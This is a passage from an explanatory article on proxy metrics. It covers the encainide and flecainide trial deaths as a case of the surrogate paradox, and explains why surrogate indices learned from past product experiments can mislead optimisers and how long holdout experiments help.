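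Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs probably caused fatal rhythm disturbances that a count of the suppressed beats did not capture. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

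### Changes unlike any tried before

Optimising on a surrogate index can work when the new decisions resemble past ones. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules for choosing which customers to treat. Rules optimised on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. A rule optimised on the surrogate index did about as well as one optimised on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had low statistical power.

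An optimiser can also find changes unlike any in past experiments, and these can make a proxy unreliable. One workshop participant gave an example. Day-7 engagement may have predicted day-60 engagement in past experiments because people who liked the product came back. A team could then raise day-7 engagement by sending every user a notification that day. Because the increase would come from the notification, it would no longer predict higher engagement on day 60.

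More past experiments of the same kind don't help with this. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the effects of new and old experiments come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that this assumption doesn't suit every application. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from, so an index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for ranking experiments. An archive of one-year outcomes is also at least a year out of date.

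A record with no failures is less reassuring when selection is strong. If the proxy rose while the outcome fell in none of 300 past experiments, the true rate of such failures could still be 1%. An optimiser that generates 10,000 similar changes might then produce 100 failures. If these tend to have large proxy effects, as automatic playback did in the invented archive, they will be overrepresented among the changes the optimiser selects.

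A company can at least check whether a new change falls outside the range of its past experiments. If past changes moved watch time by at most 2% and a new one moves it by 15%, those experiments provide no direct evidence about the new change's long-term effect. The company then needs to run a new long experiment in which a random group of users keeps the old version.

Long experiments should also include a random sample of ordinary launches and some changes that the proxy rejected, because otherwise the company will never learn which good changes it is missing. If one launch in ten now harms the outcome, a random sample of 29 launches has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful change, though each experiment must be large enough to detect the harm. The results will still take a year, and by then the optimiser may be producing other kinds of change.
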